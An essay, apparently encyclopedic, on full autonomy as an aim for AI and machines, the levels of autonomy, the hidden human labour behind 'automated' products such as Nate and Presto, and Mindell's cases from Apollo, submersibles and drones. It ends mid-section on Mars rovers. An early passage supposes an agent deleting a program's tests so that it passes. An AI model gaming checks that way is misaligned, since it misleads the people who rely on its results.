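# Full AI autonomy as a design goal, and the human roles that remain in autonomous systems

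## What does it mean to call a machine fully autonomous?

In everyday use, an autonomous machine is one that works without a person at the controls. People apply the word to robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, military drones and, more recently, software that runs on large language models. Full autonomy means operating with no human involvement at all. Some engineers and companies aim for this. Others doubt that any machine achieves it, because the people who leave the controls tend to take on other roles, such as labelling the data the machine learns from or repairing it.

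Much of the current argument concerns AI agents, which have no generally accepted definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both include some kind of independence, though not the same kind. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

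Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. A highly capable agent can still be badly aligned. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. Oversight matters most where alignment is uncertain, because a person who can halt an agent can limit the damage it does.

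The strongest version of the doubt about full autonomy is the redistribution claim, which holds that automation never removes the human role and only moves it to other people, places or times. If the claim is right, it is slightly artificial to study a standalone agent, which is an AI agent considered apart from the people and institutions around it. Alignment researchers might do better to study the human-machine system, which includes the machine and the people, procedures and infrastructure it works with. If the claim is wrong, automation can remove the human role, and the agent's own goals matter even more.

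### Full autonomy as a stated aim

Some AI companies explicitly aim for high or full autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, which the company aims to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For road vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, sets its highest level at Level 5, "Full Driving Automation", in which the system drives on a "sustained and unconditional" basis. The startup Mechanize goes further than either. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, said they would build simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy", and they sized the market by the roughly $60 trillion that employers worldwide pay workers each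 year.

OpenAI's recent statements are more reserved about full autonomy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission without the charter's "highly autonomous" wording. About six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and gave people the long-term role of deciding what is worth doing. But they also named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. So OpenAI seems to care much more about people choosing the ends than about people doing the work.

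### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Full autonomy is hard to define partly because "autonomous" has two ordinary meanings, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine can be highly self-sufficient but have little self-directedness, or the reverse.

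Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of the mismatch. The rovers had advanced capabilities for acting alone, but a mistake would have been very costly and NASA did not fully trust them, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. They had high self-sufficiency but low self-directedness, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant. A harmless example is an owner who leaves a cheap robot vacuum cleaner to choose its own route while they are out, and comes home to find it stuck under the sofa.

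On this account, designers should raise both together, giving the machine more freedom as it becomes more able to use it. Bradshaw and colleagues add that people working alongside a machine that is high in both can't coordinate with it, or step in sensibly when something goes wrong, if they can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. David Woods, a co-author, calls this "strong silent automation".

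The distinction also helps prevent a common reasoning error. A demonstration that a machine can finish a job alone is evidence of self-sufficiency, but it does not show that anyone will, or should, let the machine run without direction. Nor does a company prove that a machine is self-sufficient by removing its supervisor, since this shows only that the company is willing to do without one.

### Autonomous at what, where and for how long

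Self-sufficiency and self-directedness mean little without a specified task. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat has both for the one thing it does, but fails outdoors in Antarctica because its designers assumed it would be in a house. Their example at the other extreme is a Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous, but who depends on the rest of the team, the wider Navy mission and any other units nearby.

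A system's operating conditions are the places, tasks and circumstances in which it is designed to work unaided. For cars the technical term is "operational design domain", which can cover road type, weather, lighting, speed, geography and even whether the lane has painted markings. The description should also include how long the system can work unaided. Feng and colleagues build on a definition from robotics under which a machine counts as autonomous if it can run without an operator for a protracted period. What counts as protracted varies. A thermostat runs alone for years, until it drifts out of calibration and somebody has to fix it. A driverless car may need no help during a trip but a good deal of help between trips.

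Bradshaw and colleagues go further and argue that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, since no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation. That reason seems too weak to support their conclusion, because people who want a fully autonomous taxi don't expect it to do unrelated jobs such as surgery. It shows that a claim of autonomy is incomplete until it specifies the tasks and conditions it covers, but not that the completed claim is false.

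### The case against levels

If autonomy varies by task, conditions and time, a single scale for it looks suspect. The best-known criticism of such scales is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a task force advising the US Department of Defense. It defined autonomy as a capability or set of capabilities that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Under this definition, autonomy is a property of actions. The task force traced the engineering use of the term to the fly-ball governor, a spinning device that regulated the speed of steam engines. It counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous.

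The armed services had by then spent a lot of time and money defining levels of autonomy and drawing up roadmaps for advancing through them. Most of these efforts went back to a taxonomy that the engineer Thomas Sheridan devised in the 1970s. Sheridan meant it to describe how a person and a computer are sharing work at a given moment in a mission, but planners had turned its levels into a sequence of goals.

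The task force advised the department to stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that a mission consists of many functions running at once, and that each can have its own division of labour between person and computer. A drone might hold its course by itself while an analyst interprets every image, and the division can change again for landing. Because one vehicle can operate at several levels at once, a single number misdescribes the mission. The task force also thought the levels did practical harm. Developers trying to reach the next level concentrated on the computer and neglected the tools operators needed to see whether the system was still doing what the mission required. The resulting systems were brittle, and commanders had to fill the gaps with extra staff. Talk of levels also added to fears of machines acting without limits.

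*Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, a later briefing by Murphy, the roboticist who co-chaired the task force, describes an example. After an apartment tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescue agencies flew about 600 drone flights over the site. The drones flew themselves on the mapping missions, but people then processed the data by hand, and the hard part was turning it into something the squads could quickly share. An autonomy level assigned to the drone would not have reflected that difficulty.

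The task force proposed replacing levels with three questions about a design. The first is which decisions people make and which computers make at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. The second is how that split changes over the course of a mission. The third is what the whole system loses when one part improves. For instance, software tuned to perform perfectly in expected situations may cope worse with surprises.

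The Defense Science Board also told commanders flatly that "there are no fully autonomous systems", any more than there are fully autonomous soldiers, and that people supervise every system to some degree. This was not hostility to the technology. The same task force complained that the services were underusing proven functions such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost signal. But the sentence is a judgement by twelve experts about military equipment as it stood around 2011, and it can't settle what is possible. Nor should the agreement of Bradshaw and colleagues, who quote the task force at length, count as much independent support, since Woods both co-wrote their article and sat on the task force. (The historian David Mindell would later put full autonomy among three myths about robots, on the strength of a different set of cases.)

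### The scales still in use

Levels of autonomy remained in use despite the advice against them. The SAE scale is the most familiar, and it is more carefully defined than its critics might expect. It divides driving into three parts and specifies who performs each. The first is controlling steering and speed, the second is watching the road and responding to it, and the third is the fallback, which means bringing the vehicle to a safe stop if something fails or the car is about to leave its operating conditions.

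| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
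| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the last column. "Unlimited" there means that a Level 5 car must manage wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive in its region of the world, though it may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. SAE International acknowledges that the scale uses one set of numbers to answer two separate questions, who does the driving and under what conditions. As a result, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle an open road in bad weather is much harder to build. The standard uses the numbers as category names and does not imply that 4 is better than 3.

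Some of the task force's objections therefore do not apply to this scale. A level describes a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 when parking itself. However, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and SAE concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. Popular writing also still treats the levels as a ladder. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) explains in Engadget why Level 5 "is so hard to achieve" and places the taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, one level below.

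SAE's driving automation standard avoids the word "autonomous" because the term obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside communication or cooperation, and because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and so do not govern themselves. At every level of automation, choosing the destination and the time of travel falls outside the driving task. Even at Level 5, the standard allows for a dispatcher, who checks that a driverless vehicle is ready and puts it into service, and a remote assistant, who advises the vehicle from a distance while it drives itself.

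Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by what is left for the user to do, on a scale that other writers now borrow. They illustrate every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and hold the model, tools and computer constant. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At Level 3 the agent plans and carries out the work and consults the user, who can comment or pause it but not take over. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck (at a login page, say) or needs approval for something consequential. At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

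The model is the same in all five versions, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They also separate it from agency, the range of actions open to the agent. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second five-step scale for agency and argue that the two constrain each other in practice, so an agent should have less power to make errors when a person has less chance to catch them. They accept, for example, an agent that scans new legislation around the clock but cannot write to any official record. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses the five autonomy levels, to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

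These three works all call an agent at the top level, Level 5, fully autonomous, but they differ on what its user can do. The user can only shut it down according to Feng and colleagues, can intervene according to Safin and Balta, and can only monitor it according to the TrustX framework.

Autonomy is a design choice only if the agent is capable enough to finish alone. A developer can still make such an agent ask permission before every step. In the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues, the five levels mostly rank self-directedness, but the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level measures self-sufficiency. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, adds help a little at a time until the agent reaches a pass mark, and grades it by the least help it needed. A developer could therefore sell an agent at Level 3 even if it earned Level 5 on the test.

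Both scales mainly measure the role of the person using the machine. Neither counts the people who labelled the training data, the mechanics, or the company that is legally responsible, so a system can be rated at the highest level while still depending on a large workforce.

### Three senses of "fully autonomous"

So the phrase covers at least three different things, and arguments about it often go wrong by sliding between them.

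Unaided operation is the sense of "fully autonomous" that engineers can test. It means that a machine does its task without help, within stated operating conditions and for a stated time. A thermostat does this, and so does a Level 4 car that performs as designed.

Needing no people at all is a far more demanding standard, because nobody would build the machine, supply it, repair it, watch it or answer for it. Neither scale requires this at Level 5. When the Defense Science Board denied that fully autonomous systems exist, it was denying something close to this, and it did not rule out machines that operate without help.

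Autonomy can also mean choosing one's own final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake and not as steps towards something else. The computer scientist Michael Luck and colleagues defined autonomy by whether an agent generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues classify that view under self-sufficiency. It looks closer to self-directedness, but it is probably best kept separate from both. The Level 5 agent in the example picks its own datasets and rewrites its own plan, but these are steps towards a report that somebody asked for.

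A machine can be autonomous in one of these senses without being autonomous in the others. A machine with final goals of its own might still depend on people for electricity and spare parts. A factory that repaired itself and needed nobody could go on making whatever its builders had specified. Stated aims also differ in which sense they involve. OpenAI's charter describes systems that operate unaided across most paid work. Mechanize's plan to automate all labour moves towards systems that need no people, at least as workers. Altman and Pachocki most clearly reject AI whose goals are no longer tied to people's. Whether each kind of autonomy is a coherent goal is a separate question, and the answer may differ for each.

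### The human roles in a lift

Talk of "the human role" in the singular hides as much as talk of "autonomy" does. People can play at least seven parts in a system, and a passenger lift, which carries people up and down all day with no operator, has room for every one:

- Building it. Engineers design the car, the motor and the brakes, and in doing so fix the operating conditions, such as the maximum load.
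- Supplying data. A lift needs very little, but an installer has to enter the position of each floor.
- Setting goals. A passenger presses the button for the sixth floor, and the building's owner decides which floors the lift serves in the first place.
- Supervising. An attendant once rode in the car. Now a caretaker, or a monitoring firm across town, looks out for fault signals.
- Handling exceptions. When the car stops between floors, someone picks up the emergency phone, and a technician or a firefighter gets the passengers out.
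- Maintaining it. A mechanic checks the cables and brakes on a schedule and replaces the parts that wear.
- Answering for it. After an injury the owner, the maintenance firm and the inspector who signed the certificate may all have to explain themselves.

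## Which "automatic" machines were really people at work?

The most famous fake automaton was a chess player. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian inventor, built it to impress the Empress Maria Theresa and first showed it in 1770. A chess master hid inside a cabinet with a chessboard on top, while a life-sized figure in Turkish robes sat behind it and appeared to play a strong game by clockwork. Before each game, the presenter opened the cabinet doors in turn to show the machinery, and the hidden master slid on a moving seat to stay out of sight. During the game, the master used magnets to track which pieces had moved on the board above and levers to move the figure's arm.

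The Turk, as people called it, won most of its games, including one against Napoleon, and toured Europe and America under several owners. Many spectators suspected a trick. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a true chess machine would never lose, so the Turk, which sometimes lost, must have a person inside. He was right about the person, but his reasoning was wrong, since modern chess programs play far better than any human and still lose to each other. The owners kept the secret well, and the first full explanation appeared in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

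Amazon borrowed the name in 2005 for Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where businesses pay people small sums for tasks that computers do badly, such as spotting duplicate product listings. A programmer can send out thousands of these tasks and collect the answers without speaking to anyone, as if another program had done the work. Amazon's slogan for the service was "artificial artificial intelligence". Unlike Kempelen, Amazon told its customers that people did the work, but the customers saw each worker only as an ID code.

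### Fraud, stopgap or permanent design

Hidden labour is human work that a system needs and that its users do not see. It comes in roughly three kinds. In a fraud, the maker tells buyers or investors that a machine is doing work that people are doing. In a stopgap, people do the work until the machine can take over, and what they do becomes training data. In a permanent design, the maker intends to keep people doing the work.

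These categories overlap because fraud depends on what the maker disclosed, while a stopgap differs from a permanent design in how long the people are meant to stay. The Turk was both a deception and a permanent design, since nothing its hidden players did brought a real chess machine any closer. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built one in 1912, for a simple endgame, without drawing on their work. A company can also use people as a real stopgap and lie about its progress toward automation.

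### Nate

Nate was a shopping app, released in July 2020, that promised to complete a purchase on any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors, and in April 2025 US authorities charged him with fraud. According to the civil *Complaint* (2025) filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, Saniger told an investor in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021 an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

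To hide this, Nate allegedly had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases themselves, and told workers to promptly finish orders from a "VIP" list of potential investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which brought parallel criminal charges, adds in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figures were a trade secret. CBS News reported from the indictment that when a tropical storm struck the Philippines in October 2021, Nate set up a second call centre in Romania to clear the backlog.

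Nate did have a real AI project. Saniger bought technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to prosecutors it never completed purchases consistently. In autumn 2021 Nate added simple bots that took over a significant portion of the orders, which reduced the human work per purchase. Each bot could use only the websites it had been specifically trained on. If the allegations are true, the fraud was presenting unfinished technology to investors as finished.

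Saniger has pleaded not guilty. After a news article questioned Nate's technology in June 2022, he allegedly maintained that the company used people only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first over AI claims to investors to move towards trial instead of settling. Both the civil and criminal cases were still at an early stage in June 2026.

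### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps that it said its AI assistant, Natasha, helped build. When the company collapsed in 2025, news outlets around the world reported, apparently falsely, that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India posing as a chatbot.

*Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* draws on interviews with former staff. It appeared in The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter that had repeated the claim a week earlier. The former staff said that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of commercial language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Separately, Builder.ai used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers, in countries including Vietnam, Romania and India, to write apps for clients. The company had not hidden these developers. In a 2021 promotion, its AI assistant, Natasha, offered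 to build the customer's idea with "my network of geeks". The viral claim that the AI was faked came from a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting.

Former employees have an interest in defending their work, but the newsletter also makes a good argument based on speed. Chatbot users expect code in seconds, and a person would take ten minutes or more to write it, so by 2024 the only practical way for 700 people to pass as an AI would have been to use one.

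In 2019, though, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its work AI did. The later allegations are about its finances. The company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and Bloomberg Government's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) describes a criminal investigation into its financial reporting. The story of the 700 engineers probably spread easily because the Turk, Nate and similar cases had made it believable.

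### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the first version of Presto's own technology, in use from September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. The system could not process any order without a worker.

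Presto nevertheless told investors in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Those rates were accurate only for restaurant staff, because they left out interventions by Presto's own workers abroad. In January 2023 an executive complained internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

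Presto defended the arrangement as temporary. According to Central Maine, the company said that off-site workers helped to train the system and should be needed less over time. There is some evidence for this, as a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023 needed a person to enter about 70% of orders, down from all of them. Presto therefore seems to have used the workers as a real stopgap while misdescribing the arrangement to investors.

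Lefevre, who became Presto's chief executive in early 2024, argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that the helpers were also slowing the AI's progress. They stepped in so often, he said, that it handled too few of the unusual orders it needed to learn from. Presto planned a test without them and warned restaurants that the system would probably do worse at first. If he was right, using people as a stopgap can prolong the need for them, because preventing errors also limits what the AI learns. Presto ran short of time to find out, and Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares that August.

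### Home robots with remote operators

In 1878 Charles Gumpel, a maker of artificial limbs, exhibited a chess-playing figure called Mephisto in London. A chess master in another room controlled it through mechanical and electrical connections, so nobody had to hide inside it.

NEO, a humanoid home robot, uses a similar arrangement over the internet. Its maker, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, with first deliveries planned for 2026. The company advertised NEO as a housekeeper that could fold laundry and tidy shelves. But when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it before the launch, a remote operator had to control it for every chore, according to DroneXL (2025), a technology news site. Unlike most remote assistants for driverless taxis, NEO's operator moves the machine directly.

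1X has been open about this, so NEO is not a fraud of the kind prosecutors allege in Nate's case. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Journal* about the operators himself. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, 1X said NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights on its own from the first day. Owners can book an operator to do a chore the robot doesn't know, and the robot learns from it. They can also mark rooms as off limits and have the faces of people at home blurred. Those protections matter because the operator can see inside the customer's house, which no one at a Nate call centre could do.

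1X describes the operators as a stopgap. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the first robots will gather experience from many real homes, with the eventual aim of full autonomy. In a later press release, 1X announced that NEO was starting to learn on its own, using a model that predicts how its surroundings will change, and could now act "across countless scenarios". That claim describes the range of situations in which NEO can act, but not how often a person still has to help. Monthly figures for operator minutes per chore would measure this.

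A commentary in The Robot Report argues that the operators should stay. It urges 1X to sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely, with one group of cleaners or carers operating robots in homes, hotels and care facilities miles away. The robot and its operators would be the same under that plan, but the arrangement would be permanent, which a buyer could not tell from one week's use.

### Just Walk Out

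Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are harder to classify. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each customer picks up, and the system charges them after they leave. The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India were checking the results, and that in 2022 some 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review, against an internal target of 50. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery shops, and the report spread again, often as a story about workers in India watching shoppers on camera. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, reported for Fortune that Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, called the theory of its demise "overblown". Amazon kept selling it to small shops in stadiums, airports and hospitals.

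Amazon called the reports about reviewers erroneous. The company said its staff label real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the software, but "don’t watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, an article on the industry site Telecoms.com, suggested that people were reviewing videos afterwards to check that bills were right.

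Amazon's denial is consistent with that, because someone who corrects a bill an hour after the customer has gone is not watching live but is still doing part of a cashier's job. The main disagreement is over how many visits staff checked. Amazon told reporters that staff validated only a small minority of visits, which fits the reported 700 in 1,000 only if the share had fallen a long way since 2022. Such a fall would mean that Just Walk Out's reliance on staff was a successful stopgap rather than something closer to a permanent part of the design.

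### Measuring human work per task

The best way to tell a stopgap from a permanent design is to measure whether the human work per task falls over time. The Turk needed one chess master per game for 84 years. Presto's workers went from entering every order to entering about 70% of them in under a year. A maker's statement that people are only there to train the system is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to make and could stay the same for a decade.

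The amount of human work in a system is easy to mismeasure. The most obvious mistake is to leave out some of the people, as Presto's "non-intervention" rate does. A company can also improve its figure by accepting only easy tasks, as a robot maker would if it stopped offering to fold laundry. And a count of interventions does not measure how long they last. If operators step in half as often but stay three times as long, the human work has gone up by half. A fair comparison would cover the same tasks under the same conditions, count everyone's time and include work that has moved to the customer.

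Fraud needs a separate test that compares what the company told buyers and investors with its internal records. The strongest evidence in the cases against Nate and Presto is of this kind, and both companies knew their real rate of automation.

Human stopgaps do sometimes end, or nearly end. In the 1990s, the US Postal Service's sorting machines could not read many handwritten addresses, so the service sent images of those envelopes to remote encoding centres, where clerks typed in what the machines had missed. There were 55 centres at the peak, but the service closed them as handwriting recognition improved, and only two were left by 2013. Mail volume fell far less than the number of centres, so the main cause of the closures was that each letter needed less human reading. A few clerks were still deciphering the worst envelopes two decades after the programme began.

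### Why automation creates new small tasks

Total human work can rise even when the human work per task falls. Suppose a system needs human help with 70% of its tasks, and engineers cut that to 7%. If the improvement leads people to give the system twenty times as many tasks, its operators will have twice as much to do.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both at Microsoft Research, made a broader version of this point in *Ghost Work* (2019). The book draws on several years of surveys and interviews with people in India and the United States who did online piecework on Mechanical Turk and three other platforms. It describes what Gray and Suri call "the paradox of automation's last mile". Software that handles the ordinary cases of a job makes new services possible, and those services run into cases nobody had planned for. Hiring people by the minute to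 handle these is cheaper and quicker than more engineering. Engineers may eventually automate those cases too, but by then newer services have produced different ones.

One of their examples is an Uber driver who shaves off his beard. When the app asks him for a selfie, the software can't match it to the photo on file. Within moments a worker in Hyderabad sees both pictures and decides whether they show the same man. If she is too slow, he may lose the fare. No one had this job before the automatic check existed, and neither the driver nor the passenger knows that she does it. Much of the training and testing of AI models relies on similar piecework.

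Gray and Suri's fieldwork shows convincingly that automation can create jobs like hers. Their stronger claim, that the desire to eliminate human labour always creates such jobs, is harder to establish from four platforms that exist to sell human labour. Their sample was limited to people whose work was still needed in automated systems, so it would not have included the postal clerks whose centres closed.

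### Status and pay

The writer and film-maker Astra Taylor objects to the label "automatic". Her essay *The Automation Charade* (2018) describes a restaurant customer who marvelled that an app had known his lunch would be ready twenty minutes early. The woman behind the counter told him she had sent the message. Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" for work that companies present as automatic when people are still doing it, often for less money or, as with self-service tills, for none. She argues that the pretence makes workers seem more replaceable than they are, which lowers their standing and weakens their bargaining position on pay. She compares this hidden work to housework, which people have long undervalued because they do not see it as work.

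Presto's sales pitch fits her argument. According to The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023), the company offered its system to restaurants desperate to combat rising wages. A restaurant worker asking for a raise would have been competing, without knowing it, with another worker in Manila. Pay on Mechanical Turk was also very low. In 2018, Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks and found that the median wage was about $2 an hour and that only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

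It is less clear how much of this the label causes. Online piecework can go to whoever in the world will accept the lowest pay, which would hold wages down even if every customer knew a person was doing the job. Mechanical Turk fits Taylor's account poorly, because the businesses setting those rates knew they were hiring people. Concealment probably does more harm to status than to pay, because a customer who believes a machine took the order has no reason to thank the person who took it or ask how long her shift was.

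## What happened to the human role in spacecraft, submersibles and drones?

Nate and Presto can't show what happens to people when automation works, because people were still doing most of the work. Spacecraft, deep-sea vehicles and military drones are a better test because their computers do navigate and steer. People have stayed involved anyway. David Mindell, an MIT historian and engineer who has worked on undersea robots and is also a pilot, used these machines to argue against full autonomy in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015).

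In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell rejects three ideas as myths, and Hathaway quotes his wording of each in a review of the same title. The myth of linear progress is that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote control and then to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell thinks they tend to make the work more complex and often add to it. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own. He writes that automation transforms human involvement "but does not eliminate it".

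That last point amounts to the redistribution claim, which Mindell supports with cases. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he said in MIT News' *Robots and us*. "There are 40 years' worth of examples." In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, he said that his book had 30 to 40 examples and that human judgement had tempered the machine's autonomy in every one. He suggests asking where the people are in any system, who they are, what they are doing and when.

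### The Apollo landings

NASA first expected its Moon missions to be fully automatic, with the astronauts as passengers. The astronauts objected. According to NASA, the lander they eventually flew let the commander choose a fully automatic program for the final phase of the landing, one in which the computer controlled only the throttle, or a fully manual one. *Digital Apollo* (2008), Mindell's history of the guidance computer, found that the commander took over from the computer on all six landings.

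Even so, the computer did much of the flying. In the throttle program, which Neil Armstrong used on Apollo 11, the commander tilted the craft with a hand controller while the computer ran the engine to hold a steady rate of descent. Each click of a switch changed that rate by one foot per second. The computer had taken over the constant small adjustments from the pilot, but the commander still chose where to land.

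The new task was deciding whether to trust the computer. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) explains that during Apollo 11's descent, a fault in a radar connection took up about 13% of the computer's processing time and set off five alarms. Don Eyles, who had worked on the landing software at MIT, was following the mission from there. He recalled thinking that the crew had to abort, because his team had never contemplated continuing after such an alarm (Eyles, 1989). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, only a few of the controllers in Houston understood the alarm codes. But they could see that the lander was still on course, and they told the crew to carry on.

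Mindell sees Apollo as evidence that better technology does not have to mean more automation. He told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than NASA's mainly because their computing was less advanced. NASA's digital computer was flexible enough to share control with a pilot. Mindell puts Apollo near what he calls the "perfect 5" on Sheridan's 1-to-10 scale of automation.

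This is a good argument against linear progress but a weaker one against full autonomy. No crew let the automatic program fly all the way to the surface, so the six landings can't show whether it would have worked. The commanders were pilots who wanted to fly, and *Digital Apollo* is partly a history of that desire. Probes had been landing softly on the Moon without a pilot since 1966.

### Deep-sea vehicles

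In 1988 Mindell joined a laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, that operated Jason, an undersea robot on a long cable. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), an excerpt from the book, describes Jason as having almost no autonomy. Its onboard computer did little more than switch the lights, instruments and thrusters on and off. When Jason held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship was making the corrections.

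Until then, a scientist who wanted to see the seabed usually went down in a small submarine with a pilot. Jason moved the pilot to a control room on the ship's deck and created several new jobs. An engineer watched the vehicle's systems and worked the cable winch. A navigator coordinated the movements of the ship and the robot, and could shift the ship a few metres with one click. Someone else logged the data. The chief scientist directed the dive from behind the pilot, and there was room for ten or twenty more people to watch and argue about what they saw, whereas a submarine would have held about three people in total.

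So Jason is a good example for Mindell's argument against one-for-one replacement. Goldberg, in *Countering singularity sensationalism*, a *Nature* review that covers Mindell's book, notes that such vehicles are more agile than crewed ones, can explore for longer and do not need expensive safety certification after every modification. But Jason had almost no autonomy, so it is weak evidence about the limits of autonomy.

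Undersea vehicles without a cable run on batteries, so a crew has to recover them to recharge them, collect the data and load the next set of instructions. For decades, engineers expected fully automatic vehicles to be the next step. But Mindell told MIT News that better underwater communications made full automation less useful, because the vehicles work better with "even a little communication" with people. This is most plausible for exploration, where nobody knows beforehand what will deserve a second look. A vehicle inspecting a pipeline along a fixed route would probably benefit less from communication.

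### Predator drones

The US Air Force's Predator moved the pilot from the cockpit to a control station on the ground. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Mindell says that its planners originally envisioned a fully autonomous drone, but that it ended up needing "hundreds of people to operate". Analysts took on the new task of interpreting the large amount of video from the drone's cameras, and commanders could follow missions live.

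"Hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing which jobs it includes. An ordinary aircraft also needs mechanics, mission planners and intelligence staff, and a drone that stays up for most of a day needs several crews in turn. A fair comparison would count the people behind each hour of flight for both kinds of aircraft, and would separate those who fly the drone from those who study its pictures. The air force needs the analysts because it wants continuous video, and most of them would still have work if the drone flew itself perfectly. The mapping drones at Surfside also left people with this kind of work. The Predator is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft still needs people after the pilot is removed, but only weak evidence that flying needs a pilot.

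### Mars rovers

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, so radio signals take too long for anyone to steer a rover directly. Instead, rover planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) study images of the ground, sketch a route and send it as a set of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They had done this for 28 years when JPL published *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

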